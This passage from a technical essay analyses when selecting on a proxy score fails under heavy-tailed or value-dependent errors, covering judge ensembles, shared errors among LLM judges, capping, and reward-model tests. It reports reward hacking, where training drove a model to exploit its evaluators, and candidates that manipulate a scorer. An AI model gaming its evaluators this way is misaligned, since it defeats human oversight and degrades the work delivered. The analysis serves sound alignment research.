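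The normal term falls much faster, so single large parts eventually take over. At a total of z standard deviations, the normal term is roughly e^(−z²/2), and the other is roughly m^(1−α/2). The two are equal when z² is about (α − 2)·ln m, which puts the crossover near

x = √((α − 2)·m·ln m).

For m = 100 and α = 3, this is 21.5, or about 2.1 standard deviations of the total. The formula leaves out factors that grow more slowly than any power of m, and these still matter when m = 100. The table applies Nagaev's formula to 100 parts that follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1.

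| Total error, in standard deviations | Chance from many small errors | Chance from one large part | Share due to one large part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.26% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.02% | 99.8% |

The two chances are equal at about 3.2 standard deviations. These figures are rough, because the formula is meant for large m and 100 parts is not many, but the change from one regime to the other is clearly fast.

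About one candidate in 800 has an error above that crossover. With a few dozen candidates, the errors would therefore look normally distributed, and the calibration curve would rise over the scores that occur. With several thousand, the winner would usually have one hugely overrated part. Using 10,000 parts instead of 100 moves the crossover to about 4.0 standard deviations, which one candidate in 15,000 exceeds, so the single jump still happens but only with a larger pool of candidates.

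### Where the single jump takes over

*Large Deviations for Random Walks Under Subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) proves a general theorem, for subexponential parts, about the range of x in which P(X > x) is close to m·T(x), so that one large part explains the total. The theorem places two requirements on x. Many small deviations must be very unlikely to add up to x, and the tail must be so flat near x that ordinary fluctuations in the other parts hardly affect how large the jump has to be.

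For power laws with finite variance, the requirement about small deviations is stricter. Denisov and colleagues show that the approximation holds for all totals above √(c·m·ln m), for any constant c greater than α − 2. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite and there is no normal regime, so one part accounts for the total as soon as the total is large compared with its usual size.

For lighter subexponential tails, the flatness requirement is stricter. With lognormal parts, the total must be well above √m·ln m. With stretched exponential parts of exponent b, it must be well above m^(1/(2(1−b))), which equals m when b = ½. For 100 parts with b = ½, the total must be well above 10 standard deviations. Somewhat below this level, one part may already make up most of the total, but the others also tend to be larger than usual.

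*Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables* (Cline and Hsing, 2022) shows that, for a long-tailed distribution, every large m has a level beyond which m·T(x) is accurate if and only if the distribution is subexponential. Denisov and colleagues had already cited the manuscript in 2008. For lognormal parts, Cline and Hsing's level is higher than that of Denisov and colleagues by a factor of about √(ln m).

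Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023) study the crossover in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*. They show that for power-law parts the approximation m·T(x) fails below the boundary, so α − 2 is the best possible constant. They also cover some distributions with α = 2 and infinite variance, for which totals of ordinary size are still approximately normal.

They also describe the individual parts when the total is large. If one part has jumped, the other m − 1 parts together are almost indistinguishable from ordinary independent draws. If none has jumped, each part is only slightly larger than usual, but the parts together differ detectably from ordinary draws. At the crossover, both kinds of total occur with positive probability. The largest part then makes up either nearly all of the total or a negligible share, and intermediate shares become rare as m grows.

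Totals that come from a jump also tend to exceed a threshold by more than totals that come from many small errors. In the example with 100 parts and a threshold of 40, or 4 standard deviations, they exceed it by about 20 on average, compared with about 2 for totals that come from small errors. The highest scores are therefore even more likely to contain a jump than scores just above the threshold.

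Berger and colleagues find a slightly higher crossover for totals that equal a given value than for totals that exceed it. For the 100 Student parts, it is about 3.8 standard deviations instead of 3.2. A total error of exactly 3.5 standard deviations therefore usually comes from many small parts, while a total error above 3.5 usually comes from a single large part.

### Averaging several judges

Now suppose that m judges rate the same candidate. Judge i reports V + X_i, and the errors are independent, with the same power-law tail T(t). The average rating is the true value plus the mean error. For the mean error to exceed t, the errors must add up to more than m·t, and at high levels one of them usually does so alone. The probability is therefore about

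m·T(m·t) ≈ m^(1−α)·T(t).

With five judges and α = 3, the mean error exceeds a high level 1/25 as often as one judge's error does. This factor is the same at every high level, so the tail index is still 3. Very strict selection on the average rating therefore still loses its benefit, but the selection has to be stricter than with one rating before this happens. Selecting from 10,000 candidates on the average of five ratings does about as well as selecting from 400 on one rating.

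Averaging is more useful if true value has the same power-law tail as each judge's error. With one judge, half of very high scores come from a huge true value. When five judges' scores are averaged and α = 3, about 96% do, because averaging leaves the true value unchanged and makes error jumps of the same size 25 times rarer.

The benefit of averaging depends strongly on the index α. When α = 1, the factor m^(1−α) equals 1, so averaging doesn't make huge errors rarer. The scorer that glitches once in a hundred times has this index. If five such scorers rate each candidate independently, 4.9% of candidates have at least one glitch, compared with 1% for a single scorer. Each glitch shifts the average by a fifth of its size, but the average still exceeds a high level as often as one scorer does. When α is below 1, averaging makes huge errors more common.

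### Medians and minimums

The median of five ratings is the third highest, so its error exceeds t only if at least three judges have errors above t. There are ten ways to choose three judges from five, so for small T(t) the probability is about

10·T(t)³.

For power-law errors, this triples the tail index, from 3 to 9 in the example. The winner's advantage over a random candidate still eventually shrinks to zero, but halving it takes 2⁹, or 512, times as many candidates instead of 8 times as many.

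The difference is large in the earlier example of right-or-wrong answers with Student t errors of three degrees of freedom. With 10,000 candidates, the top-scoring answer is good 54% of the time with one scorer, about 62% with the average of five independent scorers, and about 90% with their median.

The median is less precise than the mean when errors are normal. With five ratings, the variance of its error is about 43% higher. A selector who is confident that errors are normal should therefore average the ratings, while one who suspects occasional huge errors has good reason to use the median.

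The lowest of five ratings is too high by more than t only if all five judges overrate the candidate by that much, so the tail index of its error is 5α. But one judge who badly underrates a good candidate is enough to rule that candidate out, whereas the median tolerates two such mistakes.

A median also requires every part to measure the same thing, as when several judges each rate the whole answer. The items in a marking scheme usually measure different things, such as clarity and accuracy. Their median would ignore a serious failure on one item even if every item were marked without error.

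### Errors that all judges share

Independence between the judges' errors matters more than the choice between a mean and a median. Suppose each judge's error is C + D_i, where C is the same for all judges and D_i is independent across judges. Adding C to every rating adds C to the mean, the median and the minimum, so none of them reduces the shared error.

The table shows the effect at a level that one judge's error exceeds for one in 1,000 candidates. In the last column, the whole panel shares 1% of each judge's errors above that level. The index is 3 in both cases.

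| Score | Chance of a huge error, independent judges | Chance of a huge error, 1% shared |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mean of five | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Median of five | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minimum of five | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 100,000 |

The shared errors barely affect the mean but make a huge error in the median a thousand times more likely. They also return the tail index of the median and the minimum to 3, so adding judges doesn't improve them further at high levels.

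A tester can't detect shared errors from the ratings alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* by showing that if the true value of some candidates rises by any amount and every judge's error on them falls by the same amount, all the ratings stay the same. Judges can therefore agree whether their ratings are accurate or share a large error. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs either an assumption about the errors or outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer.

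Afrin and Shihab also show that disagreement measures only the individual errors. If the shared error C and the individual errors D_i are independent, the variance of the mean error is Var(C) + Var(D_i)/m, while the expected disagreement depends only on Var(D_i). A panel that disagrees widely can therefore still give a reliable average if Var(C) is small and m is large, and close agreement doesn't rule out a large shared error.

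Measurements show that language models used as judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A typical model was wrong on about 325 items, and the other eight models were all wrong on about one in six of those.

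Kohli summarizes this dependence as an effective number of judges,

m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the nine models, ρ was 0.39 and the effective number was 2.18. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Kohli also tried better methods of combining votes on this task and three others. They closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when they had access to the correct answers.

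In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were similarly worth 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 votes. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more information than a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members, whereas the best single model clearly outperformed Kohli's panel on two of his tasks.

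An effective number of judges describes how much averaging reduces the variance, which depends mostly on ordinary errors. Using that number in the formula m^(1−α) can't predict how often a panel makes a huge error, because judges whose ordinary errors are nearly uncorrelated may still share one rare fault, and strict selection would pick out the cases where it occurs.

### Tests of combined reward models

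Afrin and Shihab tested several ways of combining five reward models on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each method picked one. The share of correct picks on 120 test problems was as follows.

| Method | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
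| Mean weighted by error covariances | 10.8% |

A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. No method differed from the plain mean by more than chance could explain. The single models averaged 2.8 percentage points below the panel of five, a small but statistically clear difference.

The test provides little evidence about huge errors. With 32 candidates, errors that occur once in 1,000 answers rarely decide the winner, and the language model solved only 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find. Afrin and Shihab did not test a median. Their theoretical guarantees also assume light-tailed errors, in which case the expected amount by which the winning score overstates true value grows at most like √(ln n). With independent power-law errors and bounded true values, it would grow like n^(1/α).

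*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to average reward models. It proves a rate of convergence for the mean of reward models drawn from one distribution, such as those from repeated training runs. But the mean converges to that distribution's average reward model, so averaging does not remove a mistake that every training run produces.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that averaging did not stop a model from exploiting its evaluators during training. The reward was the average rating from four language models, including the one being trained, which made it smoother than a reward from one evaluator. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average rating kept rising. Like other cases of reward hacking, this one doesn't measure the tail of the errors, but it shows that a search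 can find answers that several evaluators overrate on average.

### Capping the parts

A cap replaces every value above some level B with B. If a cap keeps each judge's error at or below B, one faulty judge out of five can raise the average by at most B/5. The mean error can exceed B/2 only if at least three of the five judges overrate the candidate, much as with the median.

*The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (Kerriou and Mörters, 2022) proves a precise version for many parts. It considers m independent, nonnegative parts with a power-law tail of index above 1, each capped at m. If the total exceeds its mean by about ρ·m, where ρ is not a whole number, then the probability that exactly k parts are very large tends to 1 as m grows, where k is ρ rounded up. Those k parts supply nearly all of the excess.

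For example, if 100 parts are each capped at 100 and the total is 250 above its mean, three parts are usually very large. Two could supply at most 200, and a fourth large part would make the combination far less likely because values near the cap are rare.

With the tail function x^(−3) for x above 1, an uncapped total exceeds its mean by at least 250 about once in 160,000 candidates, almost always because one part is very large. With the cap, a total exceeds its mean by that much less than once in 100 billion candidates. Kerriou and Mörters show that the principle also holds if values above the cap are excluded instead of lowered to it, or if a smooth function compresses them below it.

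Adding up limited scores across several solutions can have a similar effect. *SCAN* (2025) rates each step of mathematical solutions and compares ways of choosing a final answer. One method picks the solution whose lowest step rating is highest. Another adds up the lowest step ratings of all solutions that reach the same final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. The second method gave better results. If ratings lie between 0 and 1, one overrated solution can add at most 1 to a wrong answer's total. But the second method also benefits when a model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting each rating.

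### Capping the total, and what it costs

Smoothly compressing the total score doesn't change which sample best-of-n picks, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Compressing the parts before adding them can change that order. A hard cap on the total can also change it, because all scores above the cap become tied.

Suppose the selector caps the total score at 2 and breaks ties at random. With many candidates, several will reach the cap, and the winner is a random draw from those that scored at least 2. Its expected true value is E[V | U ≥ 2], which no longer depends on the number of candidates. The table shows how the cap affects the two scorers with equal error variance from the earlier example of right-or-wrong answers.

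| Candidates (n) | Student t error, no cap | Student t error, cap at 2 | Normal error, no cap | Normal error, cap at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 74% | 82% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 74% | 87% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 74% | 91% | 69% |

The cap prevents the decline with Student errors, because a candidate who scores 20 no longer ranks above one who scores 2.3. With normal errors, higher scores do indicate higher true value, so the same cap discards useful information.

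Capping can do much more harm when true value is heavy-tailed. Suppose scores contain no error and true values have the tail function 1/(1 + x)². The best of 10,000 candidates then has an average true value of about 176. If the selector caps scores at 10, all candidates above 10 tie, and the winner is a random draw from that group, whose true values average only 21. In the Bing tests, a cap low enough to suppress suspicious results would also have made the most valuable changes look no better than many modest ones.

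A cap lowers a high score in the same way whether true value or error produced it. The median of independent judges' ratings can separate the two, because an exceptional true value raises every rating while one judge's error raises only that judge's rating. The median can't do this when the judges share the error, since that also raises every rating.

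## When error and true value are related

Two results so far depend on a candidate's error being independent of its true value. One is that strict selection brings expected true value back to its ordinary level when errors are heavy-tailed, and the other is that selection never does worse than a random draw. Both proofs compare candidates with different true values and assume that all are equally likely to have an error above any given level.

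The assumption that error is independent of true value often fails. For example, value and error may both vary more for elaborate research plans. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that some very good plans may be easier to rate, such as those with a formal proof that a computer can check. A candidate can also score highly by exploiting the scorer. Manipulating the reader into a high rating, for example, makes an answer worse and its error larger.

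When error and true value are dependent, a very high score may no longer come from one huge term. Even when one term still dominates, the dependence can change the true value of the highest-scoring item.

### When one term still dominates

If true values have a light enough tail, the error accounts for very high scores however the two are related. Foss and Richards (2008) point this out in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, and credit Klüppelberg with the observation for power laws. Suppose that V is nonnegative and X is subexponential. Let h be a slowly growing threshold, as in the earlier proofs. If V exceeds h much less often than X exceeds t, then

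P(U > t) / P(X > t) → 1.

In all but a negligible share of cases, the true value V is at most h, so the error X must be at least t − h for the score to reach t. This argument doesn't assume that V and X are independent. The condition always holds when true values lie within a fixed range, and also when true values are exponential and errors follow a power law.

Exponential true values with the error tail e^(−√x) do not meet this condition, so dependence between the true value V and the error X can change how often the score exceeds a high level. For example, if V = √X, then V is exponential with mean 1, and the score X + V exceeds a high level about 1.65 times as often as X does. If V and X were independent, this ratio would be about 1.

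Foss and Richards also give conditions for several nonnegative terms that depend on a common factor, such as the difficulty of a question:

- The terms are independent once the factor is fixed.
- The tail of each term, averaged over the factor, is proportional to the tail T(x) of one subexponential distribution or lighter, and at least one is proportional to it.
- Apart from factor values that are much rarer than a single jump, fixing the factor makes a term exceed x with probability at most r(x)·T(x). The multiplier r(x) may grow, but slowly enough that two large terms remain much rarer than one.

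Under these conditions, the probability that the sum exceeds x is again close to the sum of the probabilities that each term exceeds x. Terms that can be negative need a further condition, since a large positive term doesn't make the sum large if an equally large negative one always accompanies it.

One of their examples satisfies or breaks the third condition depending on a single number. Two terms share the tail function e^(−x^b), where b is drawn uniformly from an interval. If the interval runs from ½ to 1, a very large term suggests that b is close to ½. But even at b = ½, the other term exceeds 100 only about once in 22,000 draws, so a second jump is still rare and the single-big-jump principle holds.

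If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the principle fails. When a term is very large, b is probably close to 0, where e^(−x^b) is close to e^(−1), or 37%, even when x is enormous. Given that one term exceeds a level, the probability that the other does too tends to 22% as the level rises. (Foss and Richards print this ratio upside down, which would make it 4.5.) About one in eight very large sums therefore contains two huge terms, while in the other seven one term still exceeds the level on its own.

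How strongly the terms are related matters less than how their common factor affects the tail. Foss and Richards show that the principle holds for lognormal terms even if a common factor causes most of their variation, as long as each term also varies independently. But with strong dependence, the principle may become accurate only at extremely high levels. If the factor is a power-law quantity added to every term, the principle fails when the factor has a heavier tail than the terms' independent parts, because a large value of the factor makes all the terms large at once.

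### Which candidates have the huge errors

One-term dominance explains why a score is high, but it doesn't determine the winner's true value. Suppose that V lies within a fixed range and that, for large t,

P(X > t | V = v) ≈ c(v)·T(t),

where T is a long-tailed function. The factor c(v) expresses how prone candidates with true value v are to huge errors. At very high thresholds, the share of candidates with true value v is proportional to their share of the pool times c(v), so

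E[V | U > t] → E[V·c(V)] / E[c(V)].

If c is constant, this is E[V], as in Theorem 5. It is higher if better candidates are more prone to huge errors, and lower if worse candidates are.

For example, suppose that half of all candidates are good and half are bad, and that errors have a power-law tail with index 3. If bad candidates' errors are twice as large as good candidates' errors, a bad candidate is 2³ = 8 times as likely to have an error above a high level, so only one in nine of the highest scorers is good. If good candidates' errors are twice as large instead, eight in nine of the highest scorers are good. In both cases, almost all of a very high score is error.

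This kind of dependence can therefore make strict selection better or worse than a random draw without changing the tail index. If the tail indices differ, almost all scores above a high enough cutoff come from the group with the smaller index.

### Normal errors that are wider for some candidates

With independent normal errors, a higher score is always better. Gui and colleagues prove that this can fail if the standard deviation of the error depends on true value. Suppose that V lies within a fixed range and that a candidate with true value v has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v). The logarithm of the density of its score at s is, up to a constant,

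−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

As s grows, the s² term outweighs the others, and it depends on true value only through σ(v). The true value itself first appears in the term proportional to s. If σ is continuous and, among the values that occur, is largest at a single value v*, then a very high score indicates a true value near v*. As n grows, the winner's expected true value tends to v*, which may be the lowest value that occurs.

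If σ is the same for everyone, so is the s² term. The term proportional to s then determines the outcome, and it favours the highest true value, which agrees with the earlier results for normal errors.

The table gives the probability that the candidate with the highest proxy score out of n is good, when half of all candidates are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The wider errors have a standard deviation of 2, and all others have one of 1.

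| Candidates (n) | Wider errors for bad candidates | Same errors for all | Wider errors for good candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 63% | 59% |
| 10 | 47% | 83% | 90% |
| 100 | 11% | 94% | above 99.9% |

When bad candidates have more widely spread errors than good ones, a bad candidate needs an error of 2.5 standard deviations to score 5, while a good one needs 4 standard deviations. Fewer than 2% of candidates with that score are good. Picking the highest scorer works best with three candidates, and with ten is already worse than picking at random.

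The first and third columns are identical for two candidates, because the scorer ranks a good candidate above a bad one 67% of the time in both cases. Accuracy on pairs therefore can't distinguish a scorer that almost always finds a good candidate among a hundred from one that almost always misses. The distribution of scores also does little to distinguish them, since half of all candidates have the wider errors in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know the true values of some high-scoring candidates.

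Gui and colleagues ran 12 simulated cases with true values spread uniformly between −√3 and √3, which gives them mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In six cases the standard deviation of the error was proportional to e^(v/√3), where v is the true value, and in the other six to e^(−v/√3). The largest standard deviation was therefore about 7.4 times the smallest. Each set of six used the correlations between true value and score from the main simulations, with up to 512 candidates.

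When errors widened with true value, the winner's average true value was highest at 512 candidates in all six cases. When errors were widest for the worst candidates, it clearly declined after an earlier peak in four of the six. At correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the peak came at 4, 6, 12 and 32 candidates respectively. The largest fall from the peak to 512 candidates was 1.94 standard deviations of true value. No true value exceeds √3, or about 1.73, so the winner in that case must have been, on average, at least 0.2 standard deviations worse than a random draw.

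At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the winner's true value showed no clear decline with up to 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual decline. At a correlation of 0.8, the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the winner's true value fell by 0.60 as the number of candidates increased from 32 to 512.

Errors can also grow with the absolute size of true value, as when a forecaster misjudges every project's profit or loss by a similar percentage. If the largest possible loss exceeds the largest possible profit, extreme scores indicate the largest loss. If the two are the same size, the s² terms are equal and the term proportional to s makes the largest profit more likely. Consistent with this, Gui and colleagues found no decline for uniform or normal true values in simulations with proportional errors and true values spread symmetrically around zero.

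When answers are either right or wrong, the odds that a candidate with score s is right can be calculated without assuming anything about how errors arise. They equal the odds before seeing the score multiplied by p₁(s)/p₀(s), where p₁ and p₀ are the score densities of right and wrong answers. If wrong answers have the heavier tail, this ratio can tend to zero as s grows, even if right answers usually score higher. If both tails have the same shape, the group with the wider distribution dominates among high scores. The difference in true value determines which group dominates only if the widths also match.

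### A light tail at every true value is not enough

Thomas, who wrote *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* with Kwa, suggested replacing independence with a weaker assumption. He would not have been surprised if selection still helped whenever the error had a light enough tail at each true value and the true values themselves were well behaved. The result for normal errors counts against this, because every candidate's error is light-tailed there and selection can still end at the worst value.

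The same thing happens when true values have no upper limit. Let V be standard normal, and suppose the scorer is exact except for candidates with true values between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with standard deviation 2. At high thresholds, a large error on a candidate in that range is far more common than an equally large true value, so the expected true value of candidates above the threshold tends to 1 as the threshold rises. If the scorer were equally imprecise for everyone, this expected value would grow without limit. If the imprecise range were −2 to −1 instead, it would tend to −1, which is worse than the 0 expected from a random draw.

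*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes a more extreme case, in which the error averages zero at every true value but expected true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. In one version, the true values v have density ½e^(−|v|) and mean 0. Candidates with v ≥ 0 have no error. For candidates with v < 0, the error is v² − v or −(v² − v) with equal probability.

A bad candidate with the positive error scores v + v² − v = v². A candidate can therefore exceed a threshold t > 0 in two ways. It can have a true value above t and no error, with probability ½e^(−t), or a true value below −√t and a positive error, with probability ¼e^(−√t). The second case is far more likely when t is large, and candidates in it have an average true value of −(√t + 1).

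| Threshold t | Share of selected candidates with V < 0 | Expected true value of selected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 79% | −1.3 |
| 25 | practically all | −6 |
| 100 | practically all | −11 |

A mild threshold still helps, because most candidates who pass it are good. At a threshold of 25, nearly all who pass are candidates with a true value below −5 whom the scorer overrated. The scorer underrates equally bad candidates just as often, but those never pass, so the balance between positive and negative errors gives no protection.

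At any fixed true value, the error takes at most two values, so it is bounded. Across the whole pool, however, the errors have a heavy tail, close to 0.41e^(−√x). Looking at errors separately at each true value can therefore miss a heavy tail that arises because errors are much larger at some true values than at others.

The construction gives very bad candidates very large errors. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* includes an exercise to find a version with limited variance, which can be done by making the large errors rare. A bad candidate with true value v gets an error of K = v² − v with probability 1/(1 + K²) and an error of −1/K otherwise, so the error has mean 0 and variance 1 at every negative true value. Large positive errors are rarer than before but still far more common than large true values, so the expected true value of candidates scoring above 25 is again below −5.

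El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when excessive optimization of the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful, as in the examples above. They study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as the measure is optimized, and prove that which version holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and formalize the law without assuming a particular way of training a model. The examples above show why a general result needs to consider more than the overall tail of the discrepancy. Swapping which half of the candidates has the wider normal errors hardly changes that tail, but with a hundred candidates it turns near-certain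 success into near-certain failure.

### When dependence helps

Selection works better when errors are wider for good candidates than for bad ones, because an extreme score is then more likely to belong to a good candidate. The scorer is no more accurate. It may greatly overrate the winner, but it rarely overrates a bad candidate by as much.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* allows for such cases. It advises that developers who use one system to generate plans and another to rate them should have a reason to expect light-tailed errors, a reason to expect training to work differently from picking high scores, or an explanation of why the dependence between error and true value helps them.

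Easy checking of excellent plans isn't enough for an account of that kind. Suppose that in the example of good and bad candidates, every candidate has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is then good 78% of the time. If the scorer becomes more precise for good candidates only, reducing the standard deviation of their errors to 1, the figure drops to 11%, because good candidates rarely get the large positive errors they need to outscore overrated bad ones.

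A proof checker avoids this problem because it also rejects incorrect proofs, which keeps its errors on bad candidates small. If a scorer judges proofs accurately but sometimes gives an enormous score to a persuasive essay that contains no proof, the essay can win even when the pool contains excellent proofs.

### Scorers that fail in unfamiliar cases

In a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considers independence between error and true value implausible for most cases that worry people. A designer chooses a proxy because it tracks true value in ordinary circumstances, but elsewhere the two may be unrelated or even opposed. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifeless imitations of people than real ones. An expert can usually judge a research proposal,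 but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy doesn't expect such failures to behave at all like independent random noise.

For example, suppose that true values are standard normal and the scorer is exact, except that each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being manipulative. A manipulative candidate always gets the highest score and has a true value of −5. The scorer ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring candidate's expected true value is about 1.5 in a pool of 10 and 1.8 in a pool of 100, but it falls to −2.0 in a pool of 1,000 because a pool that large has a 63% chance of containing at least one manipulative candidate.

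The scorer that glitches once in a hundred times fails in much the same way, but its glitches are independent of true value, so the winner's expected true value never falls below 0. With manipulative candidates, it tends to −5, their average true value. The size of their errors doesn't matter as long as it is large enough for them to win, so capping the errors just above the ordinary scores would make them light-tailed but would not help.

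Kosoy's objection applies to the assumption of independence, but not to writing the score as V + X. A failure in unfamiliar cases can still be written as an error that depends on the kind of candidate. Kwa and Thomas wonder whether the error is a natural quantity to single out, though they think it is reasonable to do so. They call independence a really strong assumption that real cases violate. They also warn that training a model differs from picking high scores from a fixed pool, because training favours some solutions for reasons unrelated to the score. Kosoy adds that a system may learn an approximation of the proxy and optimize that instead, adding a second source of error.

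Another reader objected that a return to the average is hardly a catastrophe. Kwa and Thomas replied that they had deliberately left out harmful dependence between error and true value. Earlier work had described how optimizing one goal can damage another, and they wanted to show that selection can lose its benefit even when error and true value are unrelated. They thought that failures outside ordinary conditions were probably more important overall, but found no simple assumption about dependence that covered them. They also argued that an average result can be very bad, because a random plan from a highly capable system could do great damage.

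The reply justifies using the independent model to show that heavy-tailed errors alone can remove the benefit of selection, but not to set a limit on harm. Anyone relying on the guarantee that selection does no worse than a random draw needs evidence that bad candidates are no more prone to large positive errors than good ones, and manipulation is a specific reason to expect that they are more prone.

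## What tests on real scoring models show

Only tests can show whether the heavy-tailed account describes a learned reward model's errors, because nobody chooses their distribution. The account assumes that errors are independent of true value and have a heavy upper tail. It predicts that the winner's advantage over a random answer first grows, then shrinks towards zero without becoming negative.

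### Measurements of score tails in 2024

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They then had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which Starling scored.

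The tests compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the largest values and a cut-off just below them. For a power-law tail with index α, this average settles near 1/α at high cut-offs.

The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked approximately normal, though the Hill estimate for the latter never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier suggested that they might be heavy-tailed. Their Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high cut-offs, which would correspond to an index of 5, but it fluctuated at lower ones. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's texts, because a chat model is a more realistic source of candidates than random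 tokens.

Random samples rarely contain the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences by repeatedly changing tokens. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average score would be only 0.026 higher. Picking the best of 1.7 million Llama answers would produce about the same divergence. A stronger search might still find much higher scores.

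### From score tails to error tails

The theory concerns the tail of the error X, but these measurements describe the tail of the score U. If V and X are independent, a light upper tail in U does imply one in X. Suppose that at least half of all candidates have a true value above −a. Then

P(U > t) ≥ ½ · P(X > t + a),

so a decaying exponential that bounds the tail of the scores also gives a bound for the tail of the errors.

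This inference fails if V and X are not independent. A scorer might give ordinary scores to disastrous answers whose true values lie far below zero, which would make its errors on those answers enormous. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that U can be light-tailed when V and X are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unlikely in practice. A heavy tail in U could also come from true value instead of error.

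Samples of this size would also usually miss a fault that affects one answer in 100,000. The measurements make heavy-tailed errors less likely for these two models, but they can't show which answers would score highest in a large set.

### One clear decline on mathematics problems

In a preprint from October 2026, Gui and colleagues tested the highest-scoring answers directly. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and each of 1,319 school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer twice, with and without the question, which gave 16 combinations of benchmark, reward model and input. A program checked the final answers, so the true value was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

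Only one of the 16 combinations showed a statistically clear decline by n = 256, and it was among the eight that left out the question. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored MATH answers without the questions, the share of correct winners peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval: 3.2 to 8.8). This interval is too far from zero for chance to be a plausible explanation, even with 16 combinations tested.

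Missing information seems an obvious cause, since a reward model can't easily judge an answer to a question it hasn't seen. Gui and colleagues tested this with two more inputs. One replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with a question from a different problem. The table compares Tulu with Skywork Qwen3-4B, the most accurate of the four reward models. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.

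| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | Correctness of top 1% minus average | Best n | Loss from best n to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, unclear |
| Tulu-3 8B | answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Tulu-3 8B | note instead of question | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, unclear |
| Tulu-3 8B | wrong question | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point, unclear |
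| Skywork Qwen3-4B | question and answer | 81% | +8.4 points | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | answer only | 80% | +10.1 points | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | note instead of question | 79% | +8.9 points | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | wrong question | 64% | +0.5 points | 8 | 2.3 points, unclear |

When the note replaced the question, Tulu's input contained no more information about the problem than the answer alone, yet the clear decline disappeared. A missing question is therefore not enough to explain the failure. The answer-only input also changed the format. Reward models of this kind are meant to receive a user's message followed by an assistant's reply, but this input presented the answer as the user's message, with no reply. Gui and colleagues consider this change an important alternative explanation. A test that kept the question but changed the roles would show whether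 the format alone can cause the decline.

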